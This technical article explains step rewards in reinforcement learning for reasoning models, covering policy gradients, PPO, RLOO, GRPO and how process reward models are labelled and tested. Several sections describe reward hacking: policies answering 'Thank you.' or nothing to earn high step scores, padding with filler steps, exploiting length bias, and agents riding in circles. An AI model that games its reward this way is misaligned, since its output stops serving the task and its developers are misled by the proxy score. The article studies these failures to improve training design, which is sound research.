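# Step rewards in reinforcement learning for chain-of-thought models: how they shape the policy and how they are gamed

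## How a reasoning model is trained by policy gradient

A step reward is a score for one step of a language model's written reasoning. This reasoning, called a chain of thought, is a series of intermediate steps, such as lines of algebra, that the model writes before it states an answer. Step rewards can be used alongside or instead of a single score for the finished answer. They are part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number (the reward) for what it did, and then changes so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent.

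*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, dates the first phase of reinforcement learning for language models to 2022 and 2023, when developers trained a second model to predict which responses people prefer and used its prediction as the reward. In the next phase, the reward came from checking the final answer to a mathematical problem. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 showed that this reward alone can bring out long and capable reasoning. Developers can also score each step of the reasoning, but the results depend heavily on how those scores are combined. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tested two rules for combining them. Training collapsed almost immediately under the textbook rule, while the alternative produced models that did about as well as those trained on checked answers.

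### A written solution as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a rule for which state comes next, and a reward for each action. Cheng and colleagues apply this to reasoning at the level of steps. Given a prompt $p$, the state before step $t$ is the prompt together with everything written so far, $s_t = (p, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$. The action $a_t$ is the next step. The policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ over next steps. For example, if the prompt is "17 × 24" and the model has written "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68", the state is the prompt plus those two lines, and "340 + 68 = 408" is one possible action.

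Writing a step only appends it to the text, so the current state and the action determine the next state. All the randomness comes from sampling the policy. This stops being true once a model browses the web or runs programs, because the results it gets back are uncertain. Models write in tokens, which are fragments of text a few characters long, and one can also treat each token as an action. The two descriptions agree because the log-probability of a step is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

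Let $r_t$ be the reward for step $t$ of a response with $n$ steps. The total from step $t$ to the end is the return-to-go:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_n$$

Textbook formulas often multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. Cheng and colleagues include the factor in their general formula but set it to 1 in their worked example.

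### The policy gradient and the baseline

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the policy, the numbers inside the network, so as to raise the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid p)\, R(y)$$

where $y$ runs over all possible responses and $R(y) = r_1 + \dots + r_n$. Nobody can compute that sum, because there are far too many responses, so the gradient needs a form that one can estimate from samples. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ supplies it:

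$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid p) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid p)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The last equality holds because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. In training, we sample a response and then adjust the parameters slightly to make each of its steps more likely, in proportion to the reward.

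In this form every step gets credit for the whole reward, including rewards earned before the step existed. A short lemma removes them. Take any quantity $b(s)$ that depends on the state and does not depend on the action taken there. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

since the probabilities of all possible next steps add up to one whatever the parameters are. The rewards $r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}$ depend only on text that is already part of $s_t$, so on average they contribute nothing to the term for step $t$, and one can drop them. By the same argument one can subtract any baseline $b(s_t)$:

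$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The difference $G_t - b(s_t)$ is the step's advantage. The update raises the step's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. Suppose a policy chooses between two steps with equal probability, one with a reward of 11 and the other with a reward of 10, and a single parameter sets the odds through a logistic curve. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the better step and −0.5 for the worse one. Without a baseline, a sample gives an estimate of either 0.5 × 11 = 5.5 or −0.5 × 10 = −5. The two average to the correct value, 0.25, but each is far from it, and the negative estimate, which occurs half the time, has the wrong sign.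 With a baseline of 10.5, both samples give exactly 0.25.

The natural baseline is the value of the state, $V(s)$, which is the policy's average return from that state. The expected advantage of a step is then $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the average return after taking that step. When the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, both are probabilities of success. A mistake that cuts the chance of a correct answer from 60 to 10 per cent therefore has an advantage of −0.5. Training algorithms have to estimate $V$, and the common ones differ mainly in how they do it.

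### PPO, RLOO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a second network to predict $V(s)$. It measures the surprise at each step, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, and adds up the surprises from there on with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

With $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, the intermediate values cancel and leave $G_t - V(s_t)$. A smaller $\lambda$ relies more on the network's predictions, which reduces noise but introduces the network's errors. PPO also limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the ratio of a step's new probability to its probability when it was sampled. PPO maximises $\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)$, so with $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a step with a positive advantage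 more likely stops increasing the objective once its probability has risen by 20 per cent. PPO requires training a second large network to predict values, and Zhang notes that researchers still dispute how good that network's token-by-token baselines are.

The leave-one-out method (RLOO) needs no second network. It samples $K$ responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the other $K-1$ as the baseline for each:

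$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne i} r_k$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of the whole response $i$. The policy samples the other responses independently, so the baseline does not depend on response $i$ and the lemma applies exactly. Cheng and colleagues compared RLOO with PPO's estimator, GRPO and another variant, found RLOO strong enough for stable training, and built their own method on it.

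Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek in 2024, also samples a group of $G$ responses. It subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In its basic form every token of response $i$ receives this same number, and GRPO then applies PPO's clipping. The group mean includes the response's own reward, which the lemma does not strictly allow, but the damage is slight: $r_i$ minus the group mean is exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the RLOO advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it changes how much each prompt counts. (The way the GRPO loss averages over tokens introduces a separate bias, towards certain response lengths.)

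Suppose a policy answers one problem four times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The group's mean reward is 0.5. Each reward differs from that mean by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (right) | 1 | +0.5 | +1 | +0.67 |
| B (right) | 1 | +0.5 | +1 | +0.67 |
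| C (wrong) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.67 |
| D (wrong) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.67 |

The update makes every token of A and B more likely and every token of C and D less likely. If only A had been right, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A's advantage would be +1.73 and each of the others would have −0.58. A correct answer therefore gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

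### One reward at the end, or one for every step

The reward in that example is an outcome reward, given once for the finished response. It is also a verifiable reward, because a program can compute it by comparing the final answer with a known one. The result of that check is hard to dispute, but the reward doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a response. If answer C has nine steps with an arithmetic slip in the fifth, all nine get an advantage of −1, including the four sound steps before the slip. If answer B reached the right result through two errors that cancelled out, both errors get +1.

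Reinforcement learning had this problem long before language models. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How does one teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes a simulated cyclist whose only feedback was a punishment for falling over. When the agent turns the handlebars back and forth and then falls, the punishment doesn't show which turns caused the fall and which were helping. Randløv's agent assigned blame by recency. Each choice left a trace that decayed exponentially, and the freshest traces received the most blame. This method worked after about 500 falls. Deciding how much credit or blame each action deserves for a result is called credit assignment. Fading traces are one rule for doing it, and GRPO's equal share for every token is a cruder one.

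An error in a proof may come thousands of tokens before the wrong answer it leads to, but the checker returns only one bit for the whole response. Zhang puts a typical response at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics, with an average of around 23,000 for DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2025, an American school competition. Assigning blame is harder still for models that act over many turns. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If all actions share the penalty for a failure equally, one bad tool call in turn 3 brings the same penalty on dozens of correct actions after it.

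The outcome reward is still correct on average. The derivation above holds for it, and over enough samples the sound steps in failed answers recover their credit from the successful answers in which they also appear. But this can take many samples. Suppose a good step raises the chance of a correct answer from 50 to 55 per cent. Its true advantage is 0.05, while the outcomes are zeros and ones with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Averaging over $n$ responses reduces this noise to $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so it takes about 100 responses that pass through that same step before the noise is as small as the effect, and 400 before it is half as large.

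Step rewards are meant to supply that information directly. A process reward model (PRM) is a learned model that reads the response and returns a score for each reasoning step, $r_1, \dots, r_n$. It is usually trained on steps labelled by people or by repeated sampling. Suppose a four-step solution goes wrong at the third step and reaches a wrong answer. Under an outcome reward, the return-to-go is 0 at every step. If a grader scores the steps 1, 1, 0 and 0, the returns-to-go are 2, 1, 0 and 0, so a single response is enough to give the sound steps higher returns than the faulty ones. But summing the remaining scores is itself a rule of credit assignment, and it gives the first step a higher return than the second, though both are sound, because the first step's return includes the second step's score.

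There was some reason to expect step scores to help, because graders of this kind had already proved useful for choosing among finished answers. Cheng and colleagues took 1,024 answers per question that other researchers had sampled from a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, on the MATH set of competition problems. A single answer was right 42.4 per cent of the time, the most common answer 57.4 per cent, and the answer with the best step scores 62.6 per cent. Training demands more of the scores than choosing among answers does, however, because the policy changes in response to them. Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek's developers listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts when they described the training of R1.

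### When the reward is not quite the goal

Adding rewards to guide learning is an old practice called reward shaping. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) writes the new reward as $R' = R + F$, where $R$ is the original reward and $F$ is the extra one. The system trains on $R'$ in the hope that the resulting policy will also do well on $R$. If the designer of a reasoning model cares only about correct answers, step scores added to the outcome reward are a shaping reward in this sense.

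The classic case of shaping gone wrong also involves a bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated agent to stay upright and ride to a goal. According to the passage that Klassen reproduces, in their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On a circle far from the goal, a rider approaches the goal for half of each lap and moves away for the other half, so every lap earned a net reward. They wrote that such behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". The agent learned by Sarsa, which estimates the value of each action instead of using a policy gradient, but the fault lay in the reward, so a policy gradient would also favour circling.

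In Klassen's simplified example, an agent moves along a row of positions. Each move earns −1 and reaching the goal at the end earns 100, so the best policy is to go straight there. Suppose every move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back still earns −1, so each forward-and-back pair earns 1 and returns the agent to where it started. The agent can repeat the pair forever, and it always earns more by delaying the goal. Subtracting 3 for every move back would fix this, because the pair would then earn −2, as it did without the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this sort to extra rewards that are not differences in a potential function, which assigns a score to each state.

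The circling bicycle shows the gap between a proxy reward, which training optimises, and the true reward, which is the quality the designers want. Designers usually use a proxy because that quality is hard to measure. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives the example of a cleaning robot whose owner wants a clean house. Cleanliness is hard to measure, so the robot has to rely on a learned or programmed assessment of its sensor data. Sound reasoning is also hard to measure, and a PRM's score is a proxy for it. A correct final answer is a proxy too, because bad reasoning sometimes reaches one.

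Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in a way that does not serve the intended task. The bicycle agent did this, as did the agent in OpenAI's *faulty reward functions*, which went round in circles in a racing game where the evident goal was to finish the race. Reward hacking requires no cunning, because the gradient raises the probability of whatever earned more than the baseline. If riding in circles earned more, it becomes more likely. Over-optimisation is a related term for the stretch of training in which further gains in proxy reward bring losses in true reward. Early in a run the two rewards often rise together, because the easiest way to score better is to do the task better. Someone who watches only the proxy will not notice when true reward starts to fall.

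The standard brake is a penalty on how far the policy has moved from its starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid p)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the starting model have the same distribution over responses, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the starting model rarely wrote. If the starting model chooses between two responses with equal probability and the trained policy picks the first nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. With a KL penalty, training maximises $\mathbb{E}[R(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalised.

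The policy that maximises this expression gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid p)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, if one response earns one more unit of proxy reward than another, its odds relative to the other are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times what they were under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. So a hack that the starting model would almost never have written can still dominate the policy's outputs if its proxy reward is high enough. A higher $\beta$ prevents that, but the penalty depends only on distance from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so it holds back a real improvement in reasoning just as much.

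## What a step score means and where it is wrong

Process reward models (PRMs) differ in what their step scores measure. A score may measure whether the step is correct, how likely the solution so far is to end in a right answer (its value), or how much the step changed that likelihood (progress). The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts most existing PRMs by whether their labels reflect correctness or value, and mentions a few that measure progress.

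Suppose the only reward is 1 for a right final answer, so that the value $V(s)$ is the policy's chance of success from state $s$. Step $t$ takes the solution from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$, and its possible scores are

$$\text{correctness} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the step is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases} \qquad \text{value} = V(s_{t+1}) \qquad \text{progress} = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

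Progress is the step's expected advantage under another name.

Suppose a model has to add up the odd numbers from 1 to 99, and it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. It writes three steps:

| Step | Correctness | Value | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "All the numbers in this sum are odd." | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| "There are 50 of them and their average is 50." | 1 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| "50 × 50 = 250." | 0 | 0.10 | −0.85 |

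The opening remark is true but doesn't help solve the problem. It gets a full score for correctness, a value of 0.60, which is the same as before the model wrote anything, and zero for progress. If the model had made the same remark after the second step, its value would have been 0.95, because the hard part would already have been done. So a value score partly rewards a step for the work of earlier steps.

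Correctness and value can also differ for a step that does matter. Adding the fifty numbers one by one is a correct way to start, but it gives more chances for error than multiplying does, so its value is lower. Value also depends on which model finishes the solution. A strong model may recover from "50 × 50 = 250" most of the time and a weak one hardly ever, though the step is equally wrong for both.

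*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) ties step scores to the final result in another way. Its grader estimates $h(t)$, the chance that the solution goes irrecoverably wrong at step $t$, given that it was still sound before. The chance that the solution ends correctly is the product of $1 - h(t)$ over all $T$ steps. If $h$ is 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2 for three steps, that chance is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 0.68. A true but useless step has an $h$ near zero, so it barely changes the product.

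### How a grader learns its scores

The usual grader is a language model with a different output layer. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that produces a single number, turn that into a score between 0 and 1, and read it off at the last token of each step. For a solution with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, each 1 or 0, and scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

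$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\, y_i \log r_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - r_i) \,\big]$$

A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the label is 1 and 2.30 if the label is 0, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. If a large set of steps look alike to the grader and 80 per cent of them have the label 1, the loss is lowest when the grader scores them all 0.8. The loss is calculated from the scores and labels, without checking the mathematics, so the labels alone determine what a score means. If the labels contain a systematic error, the grader comes closer to reproducing it as the loss falls.

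When the labels are fractions instead of zeros and ones, developers can use the squared error $(r_i - y_i)^2$. The score that minimizes this error for a set of similar steps is again the average of their labels.

### Labels from people, from sampling and from other models

People provided the first step labels. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a labeling scheme based on Uesato and colleagues' 2022 definition. Annotators look for the first significant error, which is a step whose reasoning is wrong or that must be revised to reach the right solution. Every step before the error counts as correct, and every step after it counts as incorrect.

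Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI applied human marking on a much larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Their dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and the neutral mark let the team decide later how to treat ambiguous steps. Labelling solutions with obvious errors is a poor use of annotators' time. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) reports that, for about 95 per cent of the data, the team therefore ranked candidate solutions with the current version of the grader and gave annotators the most convincing wrong ones. All the solutions came from one model, so the labels cover only that model's writing style and kinds of mistake.

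Because human marking is expensive, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang et al., 2023) replaced it with sampling. To label a step, a program cuts the solution off after it and has a language model, called the completer, finish the solution several times. The program then counts how often the result matches the known answer. That frequency is a Monte Carlo estimate of the step's value. Training with PPO on the resulting step scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent on MATH.

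Suppose the completer writes eight continuations from a given step and six reach the right answer. The soft label is 6/8 = 0.75. The hard label, under the common rule that a step is correct if any continuation succeeds, is 1. With eight samples and a true success rate of 50 per cent, the soft label has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 8}$, or about 0.18. A progress score computed as the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.25, so it could not reliably show that a step raised the chance of success from 50 to 55 per cent.

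More samples would reduce this noise, but the hard label would still fail to separate wrong steps that the completer sometimes repairs from sound steps that it rarely finishes correctly. Suppose a solution contains the wrong step "50 × 50 = 250". Seven continuations answer 250, and one rechecks the multiplication and answers 2,500. One success out of eight is enough for the wrong step to be labelled "correct". If the completer repairs the error 10 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one success in eight is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57 per cent. A sound step in a hard problem may also lead to the right answer only 10 per cent of the time. All eight continuations then fail with probability $0.9^8$, or 43 per cent, and the sound step is labelled "wrong". The procedure can't distinguish the two steps because it measures only the success rate, which is the same for both. Extra continuations would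 make both more likely to be labelled "correct".

A stricter rule would count a step as correct only if more than one attempt to finish the solution from it succeeds. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba tried thresholds from one eighth to seven eighths of the attempts, and the graders got worse as the threshold rose. A likely reason is that a stricter rule marks more sound steps in hard problems as wrong. Requiring only one success mislabels steps, but it worked best of the rules they tried.

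Developers can also prompt a language model to judge each step. This measures correctness more directly, provided that the judge is competent. *PRO-Step* (2026) used QwQ-32B to label the steps of systems that search for documents and then answer questions. When the researchers marked 50 of these runs themselves, they agreed with the model on 84 per cent of the steps. Agreement with a frontier model varied by type of step. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps. The reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, and they were judged on whether they added useful new information, which is more subjective than whether they were true. However, a developer would need to judge usefulness to catch filler.

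Formal proof checkers are a newer source of step labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) derives labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, and uses them to train a grader that reads only ordinary mathematical prose.

### How well graders find the first error

Researchers long judged graders mainly by best-of-N selection, in which the grader picks one of several sampled answers and is scored on how often the pick is right. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested error-finding directly, by asking the grader to name the first wrong step in a solution or declare that there is none. Twelve open models wrote solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and the Olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics then marked the first wrong step, if any, in each solution. Three annotators had to agree. If the first three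 didn't, the team added up to two more, and it discarded the solution if there was still no agreement. This removed about 30 per cent of the solutions and left 3,400.

The score combines the accuracy $a$ on solutions with an error and the accuracy $b$ on solutions without one:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a + b}$$

A grader that approves everything is right about all the sound solutions ($b$ = 100) and none of the faulty ones ($a$ = 0), so its F1 is 0. One grader trained on the Math-Shepherd labels came close to this on Omni-MATH. It was right about 95 per cent of the sound solutions and 4 per cent of the faulty ones, for an F1 of 7.7.

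ProcessBench covers only the first error because the status of later steps is debatable. If a solution finds $x = 2$ where $x$ is really 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but not help solve the problem. The Alibaba team removed such steps from its training data for a similar reason. During reinforcement learning, a grader still has to score the steps after the first error, and a high F1 on ProcessBench doesn't show that it scores them sensibly. ProcessBench also doesn't count a true but pointless step as an error, so a grader could get a perfect result while giving full marks to every filler step. PRMBench, another test, comes closer to covering pointless steps. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), its annotations sort step errors under simplicity as well as soundness and sensitivity.

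In the first results, the best existing open grader had an average F1 of 42.1. A grader that Zheng's team trained on PRM800K, counting neutral steps as correct, reached 56.5. General models did better when the team simply asked them to find the error. GPT-4o scored 61.9, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9. A month later the Alibaba team released a grader with 72 billion parameters that scored 78.3. The grader that Cheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K for their reinforcement learning runs scored 57.5. In a comparison from *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a grader from the Alibaba family was still the strongest overall, and a grader trained on inferred labels had a very low F1. The GPT-4o and o1-mini scores are almost two years old, so they are weak evidence of how well a current frontier model would do as a judge.

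Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba also compared the sources of labels, training graders of the same size on each:

| Source of labels | Training samples | Right answers, best of 8 (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (their own data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge (same data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
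| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The grader trained on human labels found errors best, and with the least data. The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the labels. There, the grader trained on the judge's labels scored six points higher than the one trained on Monte Carlo labels. The gap between human and Monte Carlo labels depends heavily on difficulty. On GSM8K the Monte Carlo grader trained on the team's own data scored 74.0 and the human-labelled one 68.2, but on Omni-MATH they scored 19.8 and 44.3. The Monte Carlo grader reported errors in nearly half of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions, as one would expect if many sound steps in hard problems had been labelled "wrong".

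The other source of error is that a solution can reach the right answer through wrong steps. In the ProcessBench data, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contained a wrong step was 3.5 per cent for GSM8K, 18.8 per cent for MATH, 32.2 per cent for OlympiadBench and 51.8 per cent for Omni-MATH. A successful continuation is therefore weak evidence that the steps before it were sound, especially on the hardest problems. The Alibaba team tested graders on just these solutions. On Omni-MATH, the grader trained on Math-Shepherd labels located the error in 1.2 per cent of cases, the one trained on PRM800K in 28.2 per cent, and the team's best grader in 64.5 per cent.

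The team trained that best grader only on solutions where the Monte Carlo labels and a language-model judge placed the first error at the same step. In a trial on the 860,000 samples, this filter discarded about 60 per cent, and a grader trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Requiring agreement removes mistakes that only one method makes, but not those that both make, such as approving an error that is easy to overlook and easy to repair.

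### Length and style

A grader can also respond to features of a step that are unrelated to its correctness. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, lengthened reasoning steps without changing their meaning, either by duplicating text or by having a language model reword them at greater length. The same grader consistently scored the longer versions higher than the originals. Since the content was the same, the length or the wordy style must have caused the difference.

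They then trained a second model to estimate how much of the score came from verbosity, and subtracted that amount along with a small penalty per token. When Llama-3-70B wrote sixteen answers to each of 500 MATH problems, the corrected grader picked a right answer 49.2 per cent of the time, up from 44.8, and its picks were 44 per cent shorter. The per-token penalty alone shortened them by 11 per cent and left accuracy unchanged. When two weaker models wrote the answers, the full correction raised accuracy by only about one point on average across two test sets, though it still shortened the picks.

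Other graders mark long steps too low. *LUCID* (2026) compares the verdicts of GPT-5-mini, used as a judge, with the true labels. The share of steps that the judge passed was 7 to 10 percentage points too low for steps of up to 200 characters, and about 30 points too low for longer ones. This is weaker evidence about length than the rewording experiment, because long steps also tend to come late in a solution and to contain calculations, and the judge was harsh on late steps in general. The cause hardly matters for training, because the policy gains by writing steps of whatever length the grader favors. A developer therefore has to measure whether a particular grader favors long or short steps.

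*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) traces such biases to the labels. If annotators tend to give higher marks to steps with a certain length, style or stock phrase, a grader can lower its loss by detecting that feature. In one example, the grader gave a score of 0.973 to a step that imposed the condition 5 ≤ x ≤ −5, which no number satisfies, and the solution ended in a wrong answer. The example shows that an obviously wrong step can get a near-perfect score, but not how often this happens.

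### A grader that reads from left to right

One fault in step scores comes from how the grader processes text, so more accurate labels would not fix it. In a standard language model, the computation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The score of step $t$ therefore depends only on the problem and steps 1 to $t$, and deleting the later steps would not change it.

Scoring a step without regard to what follows is reasonable in the middle of a complete solution, since later text can't make a true statement false. It is misleading when the response ends at that step. Cheng and colleagues found that policies trained only on step scores eventually replied to mathematical problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all, and that the grader gave these replies high rewards. "Thank you." contains no error, and a good solution could follow it. Even an accurate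 value score would have this fault. If the policy can still solve the problem 60 per cent of the time after writing "Thank you.", that opening has a value of 0.6, but if the response ends there, the chance of a right answer is zero.

Checking the final answer fixes this problem, because an empty response fails the check. Cheng and colleagues used this fix and suggested another, graders that write out their reasoning.

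### Ranking answers and training on the scores

Almost none of this shows up when a grader only ranks finished answers. Ranking tests only whether a grader prefers right answers, so a grader that accepts bad reasoning can still do well. In the Alibaba comparison, the Monte Carlo grader trained on the team's own data was the best of the four at choosing among eight answers and the second worst at finding errors. None of the four beat taking the most common answer, which was right 66.2 per cent of the time. For several open graders, the lowest score in a response fell on the final step more than 40 per cent of the time. Since the lowest score largely decides the ranking, these graders were in effect scoring the answer, with little weight on the steps.

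The best way to turn step scores into a ranking also depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, it makes sense to multiply them or take the lowest. If each is the chance of eventual success, the last score already accounts for the whole solution, and multiplying would count the same uncertainty repeatedly. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba found that the last score worked best for Monte Carlo graders, while the product or the minimum worked better for graders trained on labels from people or judges.

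Ranking answers by their lowest step score depends only on the order of the scores, so a grader that squeezed them all into the range from 0.8 to 0.9 without changing their order would still pick the same answers. Training with a policy gradient also depends on the size of the scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that step graders are often better for selecting answers, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear and outcome rewards sometimes do better.

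When a grader is used for ranking, it scores only what the policy already writes. Picking the best of $N$ samples can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most $N$, because the response must first appear among the samples. If a policy replies "Thank you." to one problem in a million, choosing among 1,024 samples returns that reply for at most about one problem in a thousand, even if the grader gives it the highest possible score. Training has no such limit, so if the grader wrongly gives a high score to a text the policy almost never wrote, training can make that text the policy's usual response.

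## Adding up step scores, and why it pays to pad

The simplest way to train on step scores is to add them up, but the policy controls how many terms the sum has. If every step's score is positive, each extra step raises the return, whether or not it helps to solve the problem, while if every score is negative, each extra step lowers the return, which rewards stopping early.

Both effects appear in imitation learning, where a learned model rewards an agent for behaving like the demonstrations. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, reduces them to three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of the states until time runs out, or enter the third, which ends the episode. If each move earns +1, the best policy never enters the third state, and if each move earns −1, it enters immediately. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*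 (2020) measured both effects in larger environments. Agents with always-positive rewards failed to learn the task in every environment, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Always-negative rewards shortened episodes, but in the GoToDoor task they also lowered the success rate, because agents ended episodes without finishing the task.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the same mistake in one of the reward functions they had a language model write. The task was to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and the function gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent walked in circles and reached the goal about 5 per cent of the time, while agents trained on a hand-written reward always reached it.

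### When a filler step is worth writing

Suppose the policy is in state $s$ and could insert a filler step with score $f$, which would take it to state $s'$. Let $V$ be the expected return from a state, counting both the later step scores and the outcome reward. The filler step pays if $f + V(s') > V(s)$, or

$$f > V(s) - V(s')$$

A filler step raises the expected total reward if its score $f$ exceeds the loss it causes later. If the filler leaves the rest of the solution unchanged, the loss is zero and any positive score is enough. If it lowers the chance of a right answer by $\Delta p$, and a right answer earns $w$, the score must satisfy $f > w\,\Delta p$. With $f = 0.6$ and $w = 5$, adding the filler raises the expected total reward unless it cuts the chance of success by 12 percentage points or more.

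A KL penalty lowers the reward for text that the starting model was unlikely to write. If the starting model would have written the filler step with probability $q$ and the trained policy always writes it, the penalty is $\beta \log(1/q)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a filler step with a score of 0.6 still increases the total reward as long as $q$ is above $e^{-6}$, or about 1 in 400. The penalty for repetition is usually small, because language models tend to give high probability to a line that the preceding text already contains several times.

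A discount factor makes delay costly. The filler step pushes everything after it back by one place, so if it changes nothing else, it pays when $f + \gamma V(s) > V(s)$, or

$$f > (1-\gamma)\,V(s)$$

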